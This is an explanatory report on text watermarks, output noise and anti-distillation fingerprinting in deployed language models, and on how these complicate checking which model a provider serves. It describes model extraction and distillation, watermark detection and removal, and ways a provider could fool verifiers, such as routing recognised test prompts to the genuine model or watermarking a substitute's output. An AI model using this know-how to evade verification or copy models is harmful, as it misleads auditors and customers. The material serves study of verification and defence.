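# Watermarks and protective noise in deployed AI models, and how they complicate checking which model is served

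## What a verifier compares, and why developers alter their models' outputs

Companies that sell access to large AI models usually keep the models on their own computers. A user sends text over the internet and gets text back, and nothing in the reply proves which model wrote it. To check, customers, researchers and auditors can give the same inputs to the public service and to a trusted copy of the model, then look for differences in the outputs. But developers also create differences on purpose. Some add watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that someone with the right key can detect, so that they can recognise a copy of their model later. Some add noise or small distortions so that a rival model trained on the answers will be worse.

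Suppose an evaluator reviewed a model before its release and still has its weights, the billions of numbers, set during training, that determine how the model responds. Some weeks after launch, she gives the words "The bridge is" to both her copy and the public service, and compares the probabilities of the most likely next words. Her copy gives 67 percent for "safe", 24 for "stable" and 9 for "sound", while the public service gives 47, 47 and 6. She finds gaps of that size on most of two hundred other prompts. The developer may have swapped in a different model after the review, but the same gaps could also appear if it were running exactly the weights she holds and adding a watermark.

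The reference model is the weights and settings that the verifier takes as her standard, and the served model is whatever produces the answers the public receives. Substitution means serving a different model under the reference model's name. The substitute may be smaller, compressed, further trained, or unrelated. A protective modification is any change a developer makes to outputs to hinder copying or make copies recognisable.

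### From logits to text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A formula known as the softmax turns the logits into probabilities:

p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T)

Here z(i) is the logit of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature, a setting that evens out the probabilities when raised and concentrates them on the most likely tokens when lowered. The logarithm of p(i) is the token's logprob.

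Suppose the evaluator's model has a vocabulary of only three words and T is 1. Her copy computes logits of 2 for "safe", 1 for "stable" and 0 for "sound". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 67, 24 and 9 percent. If the developer's watermark adds 1 to the logit of "stable", the logits become 2, 2 and 0, and the probabilities become 47, 47 and 6 percent, which is what the service reported. The logprob of "safe" drops from −0.41 to −0.76 although its logit is unchanged, because the probabilities have to sum to one. An unwatermarked model whose further training produced logits of 2, 2 and 0 would give the same figures.

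To pick a token, the software draws a random number between 0 and 1, an interval divided among the possible tokens, and picks the token whose share contains that number. A sampling seed fixes the sequence of draws. If the draw is 0.60, the evaluator's copy writes "safe", whose share runs up to 0.67, while the service writes "stable", whose share now starts at 0.47. Each then continues from different text, so two answers generated with the same weights and seed can become very different after one such step.

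How much of this an outsider sees depends on the interface. A chat window shows only text. Some programming interfaces also return logprobs for the few most likely tokens at each step, and some accept a seed from the user. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared eleven providers as of March 2025. OpenAI and DeepSeek returned the top 20 logprobs, three others returned the top five, two returned the logprob of a single token, and four, including Anthropic, returned none. Several large providers have also removed or restricted a setting that lets users make chosen tokens more or less likely, after researchers showed that they could use it to reconstruct a model's full set of logits.

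### Copying by query

That episode was a case of model extraction, which means recovering a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it. In *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe the usual loop, in which the attacker sends queries, trains a substitute model on the responses, and uses what the earlier queries revealed to choose more informative ones. The defences they list include perturbing outputs, watermarking and detecting anomalous traffic, and they stress that protection tends to lower the quality honest users get.

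Developers of large language models worry most about distillation, a form of copying in which one model, the student, is trained on the outputs of another, the teacher. Logprobs give the student more to learn from, because a sampled token shows only that the teacher produced "safe", while the logprobs show the probability the teacher assigned to each listed alternative. They are valuable to a verifier for the same reason, so a developer who withdraws them to slow copying also removes the verifier's best evidence.

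In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling its Claude models, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). The White House made a similar accusation in April, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called the accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'*.

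The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the most detailed official accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly through a grey market of proxy services. The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

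The accusers accept distillation as a technique. The agencies grant that it is legitimate and useful in research, and Anthropic called it widely used and noted that leading laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), and found Chinese entities using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways to train domestic competitors. This is good evidence that the practice is widespread, but it doesn't establish which cases were illicit. The dispute is mostly about false accounts, evaded regional blocks and broken terms of use.

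Anthropic's stated concern is safety as well as lost revenue. Its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) argues that distilled models come close to the frontier of capability but reach the public without comparable safeguards, including in biology and cybersecurity. It also reports early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99 percent.

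The form of the defence matters more to a verifier than the merits of the dispute. Closing a fraudulent account does not change anyone else's outputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns* listed several measures of this kind after the February announcement, such as detection systems for suspicious traffic and stronger checks on high-risk accounts. In September, the agencies went further and advised developers to "subtly alter responses" for suspected distillers to make the harvested data less valuable. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, considered this the most striking recommendation because the agencies want developers to make the changes without telling the user.

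A developer following such advice could easily flag a verifier as suspicious. NSA, CISA and FBI told companies to watch for warning signs that include anomalous prompts and new accounts that go straight to maximum usage. An evaluator who opens a new account and sends it several thousand odd prompts would closely match that description. If the developer then alters the answers to her account alone, she will measure a distribution that no ordinary customer receives. She could ask for an exemption, but that would reveal to the developer which queries are hers.

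### The data trust's check

Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) saw the conflict early, while working on a different problem. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, they proposed a public data trust, a national body that would gather training data from the internet and human annotators, license it to commercial developers for a share of their revenue, and use the resulting bargaining power on the public's behalf. The scheme works only if licensees train on the trust's data and nothing else. The trust would therefore plant secret input-and-answer pairs in the data to confirm that a developer had used it. It would also rerun selected stretches of the training from saved checkpoints to confirm that no other data had gone in.

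A developer could still train a model properly, pass both checks, then train it further on privately scraped data and deploy the result, a loophole that section 5.3 of the paper discusses. If the developer rents its computers from a trusted company, that company can compare a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the weights with that of the model that passed before running them. If the developer owns its hardware, the check has to rely on the model's outputs.

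Chan and colleagues assume that the trust holds the final weights, which it received when it checked the training. It would run a secret set of inputs through them, send the same inputs to the deployed model, and require the logprobs to match "to some specified tolerance". The inputs should be unlike anything in the training data, because competent models tend to make similar predictions on familiar text. The paper cites some evidence that distinct models give different logprobs on unfamiliar text. The inputs need to be secret because a provider that recognises them can use the genuine model for those inputs alone. Cai and colleagues describe one way to do this, in which the provider matches incoming prompts against known benchmark questions, sends those to the genuine model, and sends all other traffic to a cheaper one.

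A verifier must allow some tolerance when comparing outputs even if the developer hasn't altered them, because the same calculation rounds differently on different chips. Alterations made to protect a model are a larger obstacle. Chan and colleagues point out that developers "may add noise or watermarks to their deployed models" to stop others copying them. They briefly propose that the trust ask developers for their noise and watermark methods, which they think "would not be too onerous". They also concede that if only the developer has the final weights, the trust can do little to verify the deployed model.

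The passage gives no figure for the tolerance or the number of queries, and it leaves out what happens if a developer describes its noise falsely. The view that disclosure is a light burden also dates from 2023, before US agencies were recommending undisclosed changes to outputs. The report later covers how well that view holds up when a verifier tries to replay protected answers. The concession about weights still describes the difference between what outsiders can check about open models and about closed ones.

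### The question as a hypothesis test

Cai and colleagues give the verifier's question a precise form. Let P_served(y|x) be the probability that the service returns output y to prompt x, and P_ref(y|x) the probability that the reference model would. The prompts come from some distribution that reflects what the verifier cares about. The two hypotheses are then:

H0: P_served(y|x) = P_ref(y|x) for every prompt x

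H1: P_served(y|x) ≠ P_ref(y|x) for some prompt x

Cai and colleagues label the null hypothesis (H0) "Honest Provider" and the alternative (H1) "Substitution Occurred". A good test rarely flags an honest provider (a low false alarm rate) and usually detects a real difference (high power).

The labels fit as long as an honest provider serves the reference distribution unaltered. With the watermark on "The bridge is", the probability of "safe" is 0.67 under P_ref but 0.47 under P_served, so H0 is false even though the developer has substituted nothing. A verifier could detect the difference without logprobs. In a hundred sampled continuations, "safe" should appear about 67 times under H0 but about 47 times from the service, a gap of roughly four standard deviations.

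More data makes this worse. When a verifier sets her false alarm rate at 5 percent, that limit holds only for providers for whom H0 is exactly true. If an honest developer uses a fixed watermark of this kind, the chance of an accusation approaches 100 percent as the number of samples grows. The developer might pass a careless verifier's test on thirty samples but will fail a thorough verifier's test on thirty thousand.

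A test's result also depends on which quantity the protection alters. If the developer adds noise to the logprobs it reports but samples from the true ones, the text still follows the reference distribution, so a test on text passes while a test on logprobs fails. Similarly, some watermarks change the random draw but not the probabilities. A verifier therefore has to know which quantity her test compares before she can interpret a mismatch.

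The verifier wants to know whether the reference model, with some modification that the rules allow, could have produced these outputs. This is a looser hypothesis than H0, and the difficulty is deciding how much change to allow. Cai and colleagues note that replacing a model with a compressed version shifts its outputs only slightly. A watermark can easily shift them more, so an allowance wide enough for the watermark may also let the compressed model pass.

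### Who does the checking

Customers have the most obvious reason to check which model they are served. Cai and colleagues give the example of a provider that advertises Llama-3.1-405B, a large model with published weights, and quietly serves the 70-billion-parameter version or a compressed copy to save on computing. A provider may also substitute a model without intending fraud, for example by rerouting requests to a variant with spare capacity when load is heavy. In either case, researchers and benchmarkers get results for a model they did not mean to test. The developer of an open-weight model also has reason to check the companies that host it, because users who get poor answers will tend to blame the model.

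All of these people can download a reference, but customers of a closed model cannot. They can compare this month's answers with last month's, which may reveal that something changed. However, the change could be a newly added watermark.

For closed models, the natural verifier is an auditor with legal access, a role that is only now taking shape in the United States. Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and the law firm DLA Piper (2026) described it that month as the only US AI law with a third-party audit requirement. California and New York have comparable laws on frontier AI, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither requires independent audits. The Illinois act requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The auditor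 examines the developer's compliance with the act and its internal controls for compliance, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

In the version that the state Senate engrossed, the audit subsection of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* does not require the auditor to confirm that the deployed model is the one the developer assessed. The audit concerns the developer's obligations under the same section of the act, which are to publish a safety framework and follow it, to publish a transparency report with each new model, and to avoid materially false statements about risk.

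An auditor could still address the question indirectly. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys "a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model", so serving such a version without a report would be a breach that the audit ought to catch. But the developer's own framework describes how it decides whether a modification is substantial. A watermark probably wouldn't count under any sensible threshold. Compression or further training might, depending on where the developer set the threshold.

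The bill gives the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, which could include model weights, watermark keys and noise settings if the auditor can show that checking the served model is part of the job. But the developer may forbid copying and require the auditor to review materials on the developer's premises. The auditor would then probably have to run the reference model there too, on machines the developer controls.

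According to DLA Piper, a federal discussion draft called the "Great American AI Act" would have the government license and oversee independent verification organisations, and would require developers of large frontier models to retain one.

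## How watermarks change what a model outputs

Anyone who tests a major commercial chatbot today should expect watermarked text. Google was marking Gemini's answers by 2024 with a scheme called SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) announced in August that future Claude models would carry a version of the same scheme and that older ones would follow over the following months. The EU AI Act now requires providers to mark AI-generated text, and around 190 signatories have joined the accompanying code of practice. These watermarks are meant to show where a text came from rather than to catch copiers, but they complicate a verifier's comparison in the same way.

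How badly they complicate it depends on the scheme, and on whether the verifier sends a prompt once or a thousand times.

### Red-green watermarks

The watermark on "The bridge is" was of the red-green kind, which goes back to *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before each new token, the software combines the secret key with the last few tokens in a hash function, which turns them into a number that looks random. That number splits the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The software adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token, leaves the red ones alone, and samples as usual:

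z′(i) = z(i) + δ if token i is green, and z′(i) = z(i) if it is red

Suppose that after "The weather was cold and" a model gives "grey" a probability of 0.5, "wet" 0.3 and "windy" 0.2, and that only "wet" is green. A δ of 2.5 multiplies the weight of "wet" by e^2.5, about 12.2, raising it from 0.3 to 3.65. Dividing each weight by the new total of 4.35 gives probabilities of about 0.11 for "grey", 0.84 for "wet" and 0.05 for "windy". The total variation distance between the old and new distributions, meaning the largest difference in probability they give to any event, is about 0.54, the rise in "wet" from 0.30 to 0.84.

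If the preceding word had been different, the hash might have made "grey" green instead, and the same starting probabilities would have become 0.92, 0.05 and 0.03. The watermark shifts probabilities much less when one word is nearly certain. A red word with a probability of 0.999 drops only to 0.988, even if every alternative is green. A verifier who compares answers to factual questions will therefore see less of the watermark's effect than one who asks for stories.

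The size of the shift can depend on the temperature, T. *Mark My Words* (2023) points out that a provider can add δ before applying the temperature, which makes the effective shift δ/T. At a temperature of 0.7, a δ of 2.5 then acts like a δ of about 3.6. Someone who knows δ but not the order of the two steps may predict the wrong distribution.

A single answer tells a reader without the key nothing, because "wet" is a perfectly ordinary word to find there. A detector with the key can rebuild the green list at every position and count. If green lists cover a share γ of the vocabulary, unwatermarked text of N tokens should contain about γN green ones, and the detector measures how far the actual count s exceeds that:

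z = (s − γN) / √(γ(1 − γ)N)

When γ is 0.5, a 200-token text with 130 green tokens has a z-score of 4.2. Chance alone would produce a score that high in about one in 90,000 texts.

Repeated queries expose the shift even without the key, as they did for "The bridge is". *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) describes how this shift differs from an ordinary preference. It depends only on the last few tokens (one or three in the common variants studied). Rewriting the start of the sentence leaves the preference for "wet" in place, but changing the last word can reverse it.

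### Fixed-sampling watermarks

A watermark can also leave the probabilities unchanged and replace the random numbers used to pick tokens. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) uses a long secret list of random numbers as the key. For each answer, the provider starts at a random place in the list and uses the numbers in order from there, one per token, instead of drawing new ones.

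Inverse transform sampling and exponential minimum sampling both use random numbers from a secret key to choose a token. Suppose the model gives "grey", "wet" and "windy" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Inverse transform sampling is ordinary sampling, except that a secret shuffle fixes the order of the tokens along the interval from 0 to 1. If the order is "grey", "wet", "windy", then "wet" occupies the stretch from 0.5 to 0.8, and a key entry of 0.62 selects it. In exponential minimum sampling, each token i gets its own random number u(i), and the software picks the token with the smallest value of −ln u(i)/p(i), where p(i) is the token's probability. Random numbers of 0.4, 0.9 and 0.7 for the three words give 1.83, 0.35 and 1.78, so the software picks "wet" again. With a random key, either method has exactly a 30 percent chance of choosing "wet".

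A single answer is therefore an ordinary sample from the model. The key holder can still recognise it, because its words line up with a stretch of the secret list. With the exponential method, Kuditipudi and colleagues could reliably detect watermarked text from two models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B, in as few as 35 tokens, even after random edits to 40 to 50 percent of them. Only around a quarter of the answers from Alpaca-7B, a model trained to follow instructions, were detectable, because its answers leave less choice of words.

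Repeated queries look quite different. The same prompt, settings and starting place always produce the same answer, so a list of n numbers allows at most n answers to a prompt. Gloaguen and colleagues give the expected number of different answers after Q queries:

R(Q) = n(1 − (1 − 1/n)^Q)

With a list of 256 numbers, a hundred queries would produce about 83 different answers, and a thousand would produce about 251. An unwatermarked model asked for a long story would give a new answer almost every time.

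The frequencies also converge to the wrong values. As queries accumulate, the share of answers that continue with "wet" approaches the share of the 256 secret numbers that fall in the interval for "wet", which could easily be 0.27 or 0.33 instead of the model's probability of 0.30. A verifier who treats her samples as independent will eventually find a significant difference from the reference, even though the weights and probabilities are identical.

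A longer list postpones the problem, but the detector has to search all of it. Kuditipudi and colleagues show that the distortion over Q answers of up to m tokens becomes negligible only if the list is much longer than mQ². For a thousand answers of a hundred tokens, that means far more than 100 million numbers.

### Tournament sampling in Gemini and Claude

SynthID-Text also changes how the software draws tokens, but it takes its randomness from the context rather than from a list. In *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) hash the last four tokens with the key to get a seed. The seed determines a series of random scores, each 0 or 1, for every token in the vocabulary. The software then draws candidates from the model's own distribution and pairs them off in a knockout tournament. The candidate with the higher first score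 wins in the first round, the one with the higher second score wins in the second, and so on, with ties broken at random. The winner of the final round becomes the next token.

Suppose there is one round with two candidates, and "wet" scores 1 while the other two words score 0. "Wet" wins whenever at least one candidate is "wet", which has a probability of 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. "Grey" then has a probability of 0.35 and "windy" 0.14. Under a different seed, "wet" could score 0 and become less likely, and over all possible seeds the gains and losses cancel exactly.

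Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. Each round reduces the remaining randomness in the choice of word, so by the end the key and the preceding four tokens largely determine which of several similarly likely words is chosen. A single answer still looks ordinarily random because the context changes with every token. Repeated answers to one prompt all start from the same context, so the watermark biases them toward the same words there. Dathathri and colleagues accept some loss of variety between answers in the configuration that Google deployed.

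Google tested the scheme on about 20 million live Gemini responses. The rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed between watermarked and unwatermarked answers by 0.01 and 0.02 percent, and neither difference was significant. This is strong evidence that users don't notice a drop in quality, but no evidence that watermarked answers would pass a statistical comparison with unwatermarked ones, because a user who is equally happy with "grey" or "wet" gives the same rating either way.

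Anthropic compares its watermark to a board game in which players read their dice rolls from the digits of pi, starting at a randomly chosen digit. The moves are as random as with ordinary dice, and only someone who knows the source can recognise them. The comparison works well for a single game, but if the starting digit depended on the board position, as SynthID-Text's seed depends on the preceding words, players who set up the same position again would get the same rolls. Anthropic says the key and "a few words that come before" determine each choice, but doesn't give the number of words or the other settings a verifier would need to predict the watermark's effect.

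### Cache-augmented watermarks

Some schemes try to avoid this repetition by keeping a cache of the contexts they have already watermarked. When one of those contexts comes up again, the software uses ordinary sampling instead. Gloaguen and colleagues put three published schemes in this category. All three combine the cache with a watermark related to the red-green scheme and designed to preserve the output distribution on average over keys.

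If a verifier sends the weather prompt twice, the watermark influences the choice after "cold and" only the first time. The second time, that context is in the cache, so the software samples the next word from the model's true distribution. If that word is the same as before, the following context is in the cache too. If it is different, the answer continues into contexts that aren't in the cache, and the watermark applies again.

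So in 999 of a thousand answers to one prompt, the first word would be drawn from the model's true probabilities. This would help a verifier, but she can't rely on it, because the earlier proposals don't specify how a working service would manage the cache. Gloaguen and colleagues consider both a separate cache for each user and one shared by all users, with the provider emptying it after a set number of answers. With a shared cache, the verifier's results would depend on what other users had recently typed.

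SynthID-Text has a milder version called repeated context masking, which skips the watermark at any context that has already occurred within the last K responses. Dathathri and colleagues set K to 1 in most of their experiments, so contexts are tracked only within a single response, and the next answer to the same prompt starts with none masked.

### What "distortion-free" promises

Developers describe many of these schemes as distortion-free, and a verifier could take that to mean her comparison is safe. The definition that Kuditipudi and colleagues give is narrower. Let μ be the model's distribution over the next token, ξ the random key entry, and Γ the rule that turns the two into a token. The rule is distortion-free if, for every token y,

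P(Γ(ξ, μ) = y) = μ(y)

where the probability is over the random choice of ξ. The promise is about an average over keys, and a deployed service has one key.

*Towards Better Statistical Understanding of Watermarking LLMs* (2024) states that both of Kuditipudi's methods distort the output distribution under every individual key, although the distortion averages to zero over keys. In the weather example, a key entry that selects "wet" replaces probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 with 0, 1 and 0, a total variation distance of 0.7. The average distance for a key entry, weighted by how often each word comes up, is 0.62, which is larger than the 0.54 from the red-green watermark.

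Averaged over keys, a distortion-free scheme gives exactly the model's original probabilities, but the red-green rule does not. If each of the three words has an even chance of being green, averaging over all possible green lists gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.24, because the rule favours unlikely words a little too often. A verifier can approximate the average over keys by collecting one answer to each of many unrelated prompts, since every new context acts like a new draw of the key.

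Definitions of a "non-distortionary" watermark also differ in how much text they cover. Dathathri and colleagues rank the definitions by strength. The weakest covers a single token, a stronger one covers a whole response, and the strongest covers a series of responses. Gemini's configuration preserves the distribution of one response but doesn't guarantee this for a thousand responses taken together, which is the kind of sample a verifier usually collects. Kuditipudi and colleagues don't count schemes that hash the preceding tokens as non-distortionary, because a repeated context produces the same random numbers. They found the bias easy to see with prompts such as a request for a list of 20 movies. Dathathri and colleagues count a closely related scheme as non-distortionary once they add masking.

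The term also does not mean undetectable, although some papers that introduced such schemes suggested it did. Gloaguen and colleagues tested seven variants from the red-green, fixed-sampling and cache-augmented families on five open models, and could easily detect all three families from text answers alone.

### Planted wrong answers

Some older watermarks consisted of a few deliberately wrong answers. The owner of an image classifier would choose a trigger set of inputs with incorrect labels and train the model to reproduce those labels. A suspect model that gave the same wrong labels was almost certainly a copy. This worked against theft of the weights but failed against model extraction, where the copier trains a new model without seeing the trigger set.

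In *DAWN*, Szyller, Marchal and colleagues (2019) moved the watermarking from the model to the prediction service. Their system computes a keyed hash of every incoming query. If the first half of the hash falls below a threshold, the system returns a wrong answer by shuffling the model's top predictions in an order set by the second half. The system alters its answers to fewer than 0.5 percent of queries, which reportedly lowers accuracy by 0.03 to 0.5 percent. A copy trained on the responses reproduces the wrong answers. Because each customer sends different queries, those wrong answers also identify the account that collected them.

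The copy needs to reproduce only some of the planted answers. For a classifier with 256 categories and 70 planted answers, the owner can allow mismatches on 80 percent of the planted answers, and the probability that an unrelated model passes is still below 2⁻⁶⁴.

For a verifier, DAWN is almost the opposite of a text watermark. Repeating a query reveals nothing, because the same input always gets the same answer, whoever sends it. The served model's answers would match the reference exactly except on perhaps five inputs in a thousand, where they would contradict it. A compressed or retrained model would be more likely to differ slightly on many inputs and to change its answer mainly where the original model had low confidence. However, DAWN predates large language models and was tested on image classifiers with up to 256 categories. Confidently wrong answers to one question in two hundred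 would bother a chatbot's customers much more than an image classifier's.

### Antidistillation fingerprinting

The newest designs return to the red-green idea but account for how a student model learns from the output. In *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026) observe that the ordinary rule favors all green tokens equally, regardless of what a student will learn from them. They instead choose each token's shift by its expected effect on a student's training, adapting antidistillation sampling, an earlier method meant to make copies worse.

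The developer doesn't know which student a copier will train, so a small proxy model stands in for it. Let q(i) be the probability that the proxy gives to token i, and let L be the total probability it gives to green tokens. The shifted logit is:

z′(i) = z(i) + λ·q(i)·(g(i) − L), where g(i) is 1 if token i is green and 0 if it is red

The quantity after λ approximates how much one training step on token i would raise the proxy's probability of writing green tokens. Calculating that effect exactly for every token would take a lot of compute, so Xu and colleagues assume that training moves all the logits about equally easily and independently. They prove this for the case where only the model's last layer is trainable.

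Because of the factor q(i), the method changes the output most when several words are plausible. Suppose the proxy and the teacher agree, and "grey" has a probability of 0.98 while "wet", the only green word, has 0.01. A λ of 64 raises "wet" to about 0.03. A red-green watermark with a δ of 5, which left the teacher about as accurate in the experiments, would raise it to 0.6 and often put an odd word in the text. But with the original probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the same λ makes "wet" almost certain.

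To test a suspect, the developer measures the average probability g with which it writes green tokens after n contexts, and computes a cautious p-value:

p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²)

If γ is 0.5 and the student writes green tokens 52 percent of the time, testing a thousand contexts gives a p-value of 0.45, which provides essentially no evidence. Testing ten thousand contexts gives a p-value of 0.0003.

Xu and colleagues ran their main tests on school mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. In one comparison at equal teacher accuracy, the p-value was 0.09 for the red-green watermark and 0.01 for the new method. They also trained 100 fingerprinted students with each method and 100 clean ones. In the most realistic setting, where the developer can only sample the student's text and the proxy is a different model, the new method detected 55 percent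 of the fingerprinted students with no false positives among the clean ones. The red-green watermark detected 24 percent.

At the settings that produced the 55 and 24 percent results, the teacher answered only 67 and 66 percent of the problems correctly, compared with around 80 percent at the weaker settings that Xu and colleagues illustrate. No company would impose that loss of accuracy on paying customers. Xu and colleagues expect developers to switch the fingerprint on only for streams of requests that look like extraction, and they find that it weakens as the fingerprinted share of the student's training data falls. If a verifier's odd prompts were mistaken for extraction, she could find the service less accurate than her reference and unusually uniform in wording, as a cheaper substitute might also be.

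### Whether copies inherit the mark

Fingerprinting depends on an effect called radioactivity, in which a model trained on watermarked text picks up a detectable trace of the watermark. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) reports detecting the trace with a p-value of 10⁻⁵ when no more than 5 percent of the fine-tuning data was watermarked.

The strength of the trace depends heavily on how many preceding tokens go into the hash. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated 200,000 question-and-answer pairs with a watermarked teacher model, trained a student model on them, and looked for the watermark in the student's output. The table gives their median p-values for samples of a million tokens.

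| Preceding tokens in the hash | Red-green | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 × 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁹ | 6 × 10⁻⁴⁰²⁸ |
| 1 | 5 × 10⁻²⁵³⁷ | 6 × 10⁻⁸⁸⁷ |
| 2 | 2 × 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

If the green list doesn't depend on preceding tokens, it never changes, and the student only has to learn to favour certain words. If it depends on the previous three tokens, the student has to learn separate preferences for a vast number of short phrases, most of which it has rarely or never seen. Dathathri and colleagues hash four tokens in their experiments. If Gemini and Claude do the same, a test of this kind would probably find no trace of the watermark in a model distilled from them.

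A developer with access to the student's weights can run further tests. *TextSeal* (2026) feeds the original training texts back into an open-weight student and checks whether its top prediction at each step tends to be a token the watermark favoured. *Watermark Basins* (October 2026) looks for a trace in the student's parameters. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers shifts those parameters in a direction that reflects the task, and watermarked answers add a small shift specific to the key. The method compares how closely the student aligns with the real key and with decoy keys the teacher never used.

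Someone determined to copy a watermarked model by training a student model on its outputs can often remove the trace the watermark leaves. Pan and colleagues tried removing it both before and after training. Their best method reduced detection to about the level of an unwatermarked model, and the student kept what it had learned.

Partly in response, some researchers now put the mark in the model's behaviour, which rewording is less likely to erase. In *Asking Back*, Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues (2026) gave a 70-billion-parameter Llama teacher distinctive habits of interaction and trained 63 students on its answers. Relative to the teacher, students from the Gemma family reproduced the habits with 89 percent fidelity, OLMo students with 81 percent and Qwen students with 45 percent. When the prompts were paraphrased, the teacher kept only about 66 percent of the mark, and the students kept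 between 21 and 112 percent relative to the teacher. *Radioactive Feedback* (October 2026) shows that a mark can pass to a student that never sees the teacher's writing and learns only from the scores the teacher gives it. The mark appears in the form of the student's answers and in how it solves problems. It remained detectable after further training, though targeted removal weakened it. Such marks would make a verifier's job harder, because she would also expect new conversational habits after a change of model.

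None of these watermarks prevents a student model from learning from marked text. In the *TextSeal* experiment, students trained on unmarked text reached 78.8 percent accuracy, and those trained on text with one of three watermarks, including SynthID, reached 81.0, 78.8 and 77.7 percent. A watermark gives the developer evidence for a lawsuit or a public accusation, but only after the model has been copied.

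Finding the right watermark in a service's answers doesn't establish that the service runs the reference model, because a smaller model distilled from the reference might inherit a trace of the same watermark. A provider who wanted a stronger match could run the smaller model's probabilities through the reference model's watermarking software, which works on any probabilities it receives.

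## How noise, poisoned outputs and withheld data hinder copying

Watermarks only help a developer recognise a copy of its model, but other measures are meant to make the copy worse. The developer can add noise to the model's outputs, distort them to mislead a student model trained on them, or withhold the most informative parts. These changes can also make the outputs less useful to customers, so most of the research is on changes that hurt the copier more than the customer.

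### Poisoned scores from image classifiers

This work began with image classifiers sold as online services, which return a probability for each category that a copier can train on. A defence called prediction poisoning mixes the true output with a misleading one. Kariyappa and Qureshi (2019), in *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation*, give the formula as:

y′ = (1 − α)·f(x) + α·η

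Here f(x) is the true set of probabilities for image x, η is the poisoning distribution, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the answer is poison. When the copier's model trains on an answer, the gradient gives the direction in which its weights change. The service chooses the η that turns this direction as far as possible from the one the true answer would have produced.

Suppose a classifier gives a photograph probabilities of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and η puts everything on "fox". With α at 0.3, the customer receives 0.49, 0.14 and 0.37. The top answer is still "cat", but a copier who trains on these numbers learns that the animal looks a lot like a fox. Once α passes 0.375, "fox" overtakes "cat" and honest customers get a wrong answer. The total variation distance from the true output is 0.27 when α is 0.3. This distance never exceeds α, so a verifier who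 knew α would know the largest gap to expect.

Kariyappa and Qureshi object that the poisoned answer stays correlated with the true one and so leaks information about it. Computing η also takes several gradient calculations per query, which increases the computation per answer by orders of magnitude. Their alternative, adaptive misinformation, leaves most answers unchanged. It relies on the fact that copiers seldom have the developer's training images and use whatever they can find, such as cat photographs sent to a classifier of dog breeds. A classifier rarely assigns any category a high probability for such an image, so the service checks the largest probability in its own output. If that probability is high, the customer gets the normal answer, and if it is low, the service shifts to the output of a second model trained to give the correct category a low probability.

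On a set of flower photographs, adaptive misinformation cut the copy's accuracy to 14.3 percent, while prediction poisoning left it at 63.6 percent. Honest customers got about 91 percent accuracy under both defences. These effects depend on the copier sending unusual images. Adaptive misinformation would also mislead a verifier who followed Chan and colleagues' advice to test with inputs unlike the training data.

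Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *QUEEN*, came to nearly the opposite view of which queries are dangerous. In their preliminary experiments, typical examples of a category trained a better classifier than atypical ones. Their system therefore gives each query a sensitivity score:

s = ½·erfc((d − d̄)/d̄)

Here, d is the distance between the query and the centre of its category, measured in the classifier's internal representation of images, and d̄ is a typical distance for that category. The function erfc falls smoothly from 2 to 0. A query at the centre scores 0.92, one at the typical distance scores 0.5, and one twice as far away scores 0.08.

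QUEEN also tracks, for each category, how much of the sensitive region past queries have covered. Below a threshold, the system only blurs the probabilities. Above it, the system tries to push the copy's training in the wrong direction. It estimates the unfinished copy's current answer by averaging the answers of several stand-in models trained on parts of the developer's data. If the copy would give "cat" a probability of 0.5 and the true answer is 0.7, training on the true answer would raise the copy's figure, so the system returns a figure below 0.5. The same photograph can therefore get different answers depending on which queries came before it.

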